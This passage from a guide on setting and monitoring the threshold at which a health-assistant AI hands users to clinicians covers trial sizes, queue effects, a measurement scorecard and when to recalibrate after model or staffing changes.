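Splitting the users also makes the trial much smaller, because pooling them hides two large effects that point in opposite directions. By the sample-size formula for a handoff trial, distinguishing 5 percent harm from 5.4 percent takes about 48,000 users in each group, or nearly ten months of this service's users. Distinguishing 15 percent from 10 percent takes about 680 in each group, and 2.5 percent from 4.25 percent takes about 1,700. The service has enough users to fill both smaller trials in one month, though they would have to exclude anyone it would be unethical to keep from a clinician.

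An operator that tries many thresholds on the same data and picks the best will tend to pick one that did well partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues guard against this by choosing the threshold on half of their 750 cases and testing it on the other half. They also aim 5 percentage points above the reliability they need. If the threshold fails on the second half, the operator should collect new cases before trying another, because adjusting the threshold to fit the test cases would bring back the problem.

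### What shorter queues would change

If the clinic sees 1,200 of these users a month instead of 6,000, everyone should wait less. Suppose the shorter wait raises the highest-risk group's reach rate from 60 to 75 percent. Harm in that group falls from 200 to 170, and the total falls from 400 to 370 even if the AI stops helping. Earlier treatment might also lower the 6 percent harm rate. But if the clinic cuts staff in proportion to appointments, the wait stays the same and users get none of these gains.

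The evidence that shorter waits improve attendance is mixed. *Preoperative waiting time and no-show risk in day surgery* found that patients were more likely to miss their operation the longer they waited, with a clearer rise after about six days. A Lithuanian study, *Evaluating the reasons for nonattendance to outpatient consultations*, did not confirm that longer waits lead to more missed appointments. The operator should plot its own reach rate against waiting time before assuming that shorter waits will raise it.

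A shorter queue also changes which cases are worth handing off. Cases in the band from 2,001 to 2,500 did slightly worse with a handoff, but a modest rise in their reach rate could make the handoff worthwhile. If the operator then lowers the threshold, the queue grows again, so the operator should make such changes in small steps and wait for the queue to settle before measuring the result.

The threshold could also change with the queue from hour to hour. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies how social media platforms choose posts for human review, and shows that a fixed threshold can send too many posts to reviewers at busy times and too few at quiet ones. Like Saketos and colleagues, Lykouris and Weng weigh the AI's expected errors against the added delay, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting.

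That delay grows quickly. In a simple version of the model by Saketos and colleagues, where staff clear a queue one case at a time and no new cases arrive, the tenth case adds ten times as much waiting as the first. But their policy stops deferring when the queue is full, which would be dangerous for the sickest users of a health assistant. The operator should let the threshold move only for borderline cases, keep places in the queue for the highest-risk users, and send them to another service if those places run out.

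### The scorecard

*Building a performance measurement framework for telephone triage services in Finland* reports that medical helplines had no reliable and comprehensive framework for measuring their overall performance. An operator of a health assistant will probably have to build its own. The scorecard below is one proposal, which allows 48 hours to reach a clinician.

| Measure | Data source | Warning sign | Response |
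|---|---|---|---|
| Reach within 48 hours | Clinic records matched to the assistant's handoffs | The rate nears or drops below break-even | Book appointments within the chat, send reminders, or let the AI keep helping |
| Facts transferred | A sample of handoff notes scored against clinicians' lists of what they need | Missing or false facts that could change a decision | Correct the AI's questions or the note's format |
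| Wrong proposals corrected | Planted errors and second reviews | Clinicians introduce more harm than they prevent | Reduce their workload, or give them different cases |
| Problems solved without repeat contact | Contact records from every channel, plus calls to a sample of users who don't return | Fewer users return, but more of those called still have the problem | Find out why they gave up, and reopen their cases |
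| Outcomes for everyone handed off | Health records, plus intensive follow-up of a random sample of missing users | More harm than the estimate for the AI alone | Raise the threshold, or let the AI keep helping |
| Harm among cases the AI kept | A random sample followed for 14 days, with extra cases from just below the threshold | More harm than similar users suffer after a handoff | Lower the threshold for that type of case |
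| Waiting time for others | Clinic records for patients who never used the assistant | The slowest tenth wait longer when handoffs rise | Add staff, or raise the threshold |
| Each of these by user group | The same records, split by risk, age, language and type of problem | One group does worse while the average holds steady | Change the route or the threshold for that group |

The number of users who reach a clinician has to come from the clinic because the assistant's messages can be an unreliable measure of it. In the Airbnb trial, Zhao and colleagues found far fewer messages about transfers but almost as many actual handoffs.

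Measurement should start when the assistant makes the handoff. NHS England's *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025 26* sets useful standards for the NHS 111 helpline, including that callers abandon no more than 3 percent of calls and that clinicians make at least 90 percent of call-backs within the agreed time. But the count of abandoned calls leaves out people who hang up during the automated menu. Callers who got through the menu abandoned 3.1 percent of calls in April 2026, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note IUCADC April 2026* (2026). *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* counted everyone who hung up before speaking to a health adviser in 2022, and found nearly 3.7 million, or about 18 percent of calls. The service may have improved since then, but the 2022 figure also includes people who hung up during the menu. The study reports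 no known earlier research on what happened to those callers.

Operators are most likely to leave out the cases the AI kept, because users don't complain about not being handed off. Saketos and colleagues describe this problem in a system that learns only from the cases it defers. If the system initially overestimates the AI's accuracy on one type of question, it stops deferring those questions and never gets the answers that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore favours deferral until it has enough evidence. A health assistant can instead follow up a random sample of kept cases. In the example, a sample of 1,000 from the 8,000 lower-risk users would put their rate of harm between about 1.5 and 3.5 percent, which is enough to show that it is lower than the 4.25 percent rate after a handoff.

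An average can hide groups that the service is failing. The US suicide and crisis line, 988, answered about 90 percent of calls in September 2025, but state rates ranged from about 57 to 100 percent, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the federal auditor GAO. An operator that refers users to 988 might need a different backup in the states with the lowest answer rates. The reason for the handoff also matters, since Wang and colleagues found more repeat contact after emotional escalations but not after technical ones.

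Tracking seven measures for each of six groups gives 42 figures a month, and about two could look significantly worse by chance. The operator should respond at once to any sign of serious harm, but wait for a second month's data before changing the threshold over a small rise in repeat contact.

### When to repeat the exercise

A new model needs a new threshold even if it is no more accurate overall, because the same threshold, such as 0.7, can select very different cases. Chatrath and colleagues tested AI systems on audits of patient records, using each system's stated confidence to decide which audits needed human review. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To meet the same 76 percent target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. The researchers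 assumed that reviewers would be right 90 percent of the time, so the exact shares may not hold in practice.

The operator can first run the new model on stored cases and reset the threshold so that it hands off about the same number of users. This is only a preliminary check, because the new model may ask different questions, which users would have answered differently. The operator should run a new randomised trial in the bands nearest the threshold soon after launch.

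Staffing changes matter because clinicians' performance varies. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 82.74 percent in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning. After a change in shifts, workload or staff numbers, the operator should remeasure reach, waiting times and correction rates, and compare results by time of day. It doesn't need to repeat the estimate of harm with the AI alone, since the AI hasn't changed.

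If a flu outbreak doubles the number of high-risk users but each group's harm rates stay the same, the operator may only need to recalculate the totals and check that the clinic has room. If the assistant opens to children or adds a new language, the old rates may not apply, and the operator has to measure them for the new group. Until the operator has those results, it should use a cautious threshold for the new users and let the AI keep helping anyone who doesn't reach a clinician.

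Small unannounced changes can also add up, so the operator should repeat the trial near the threshold at least once a year, even when no major change has been announced.
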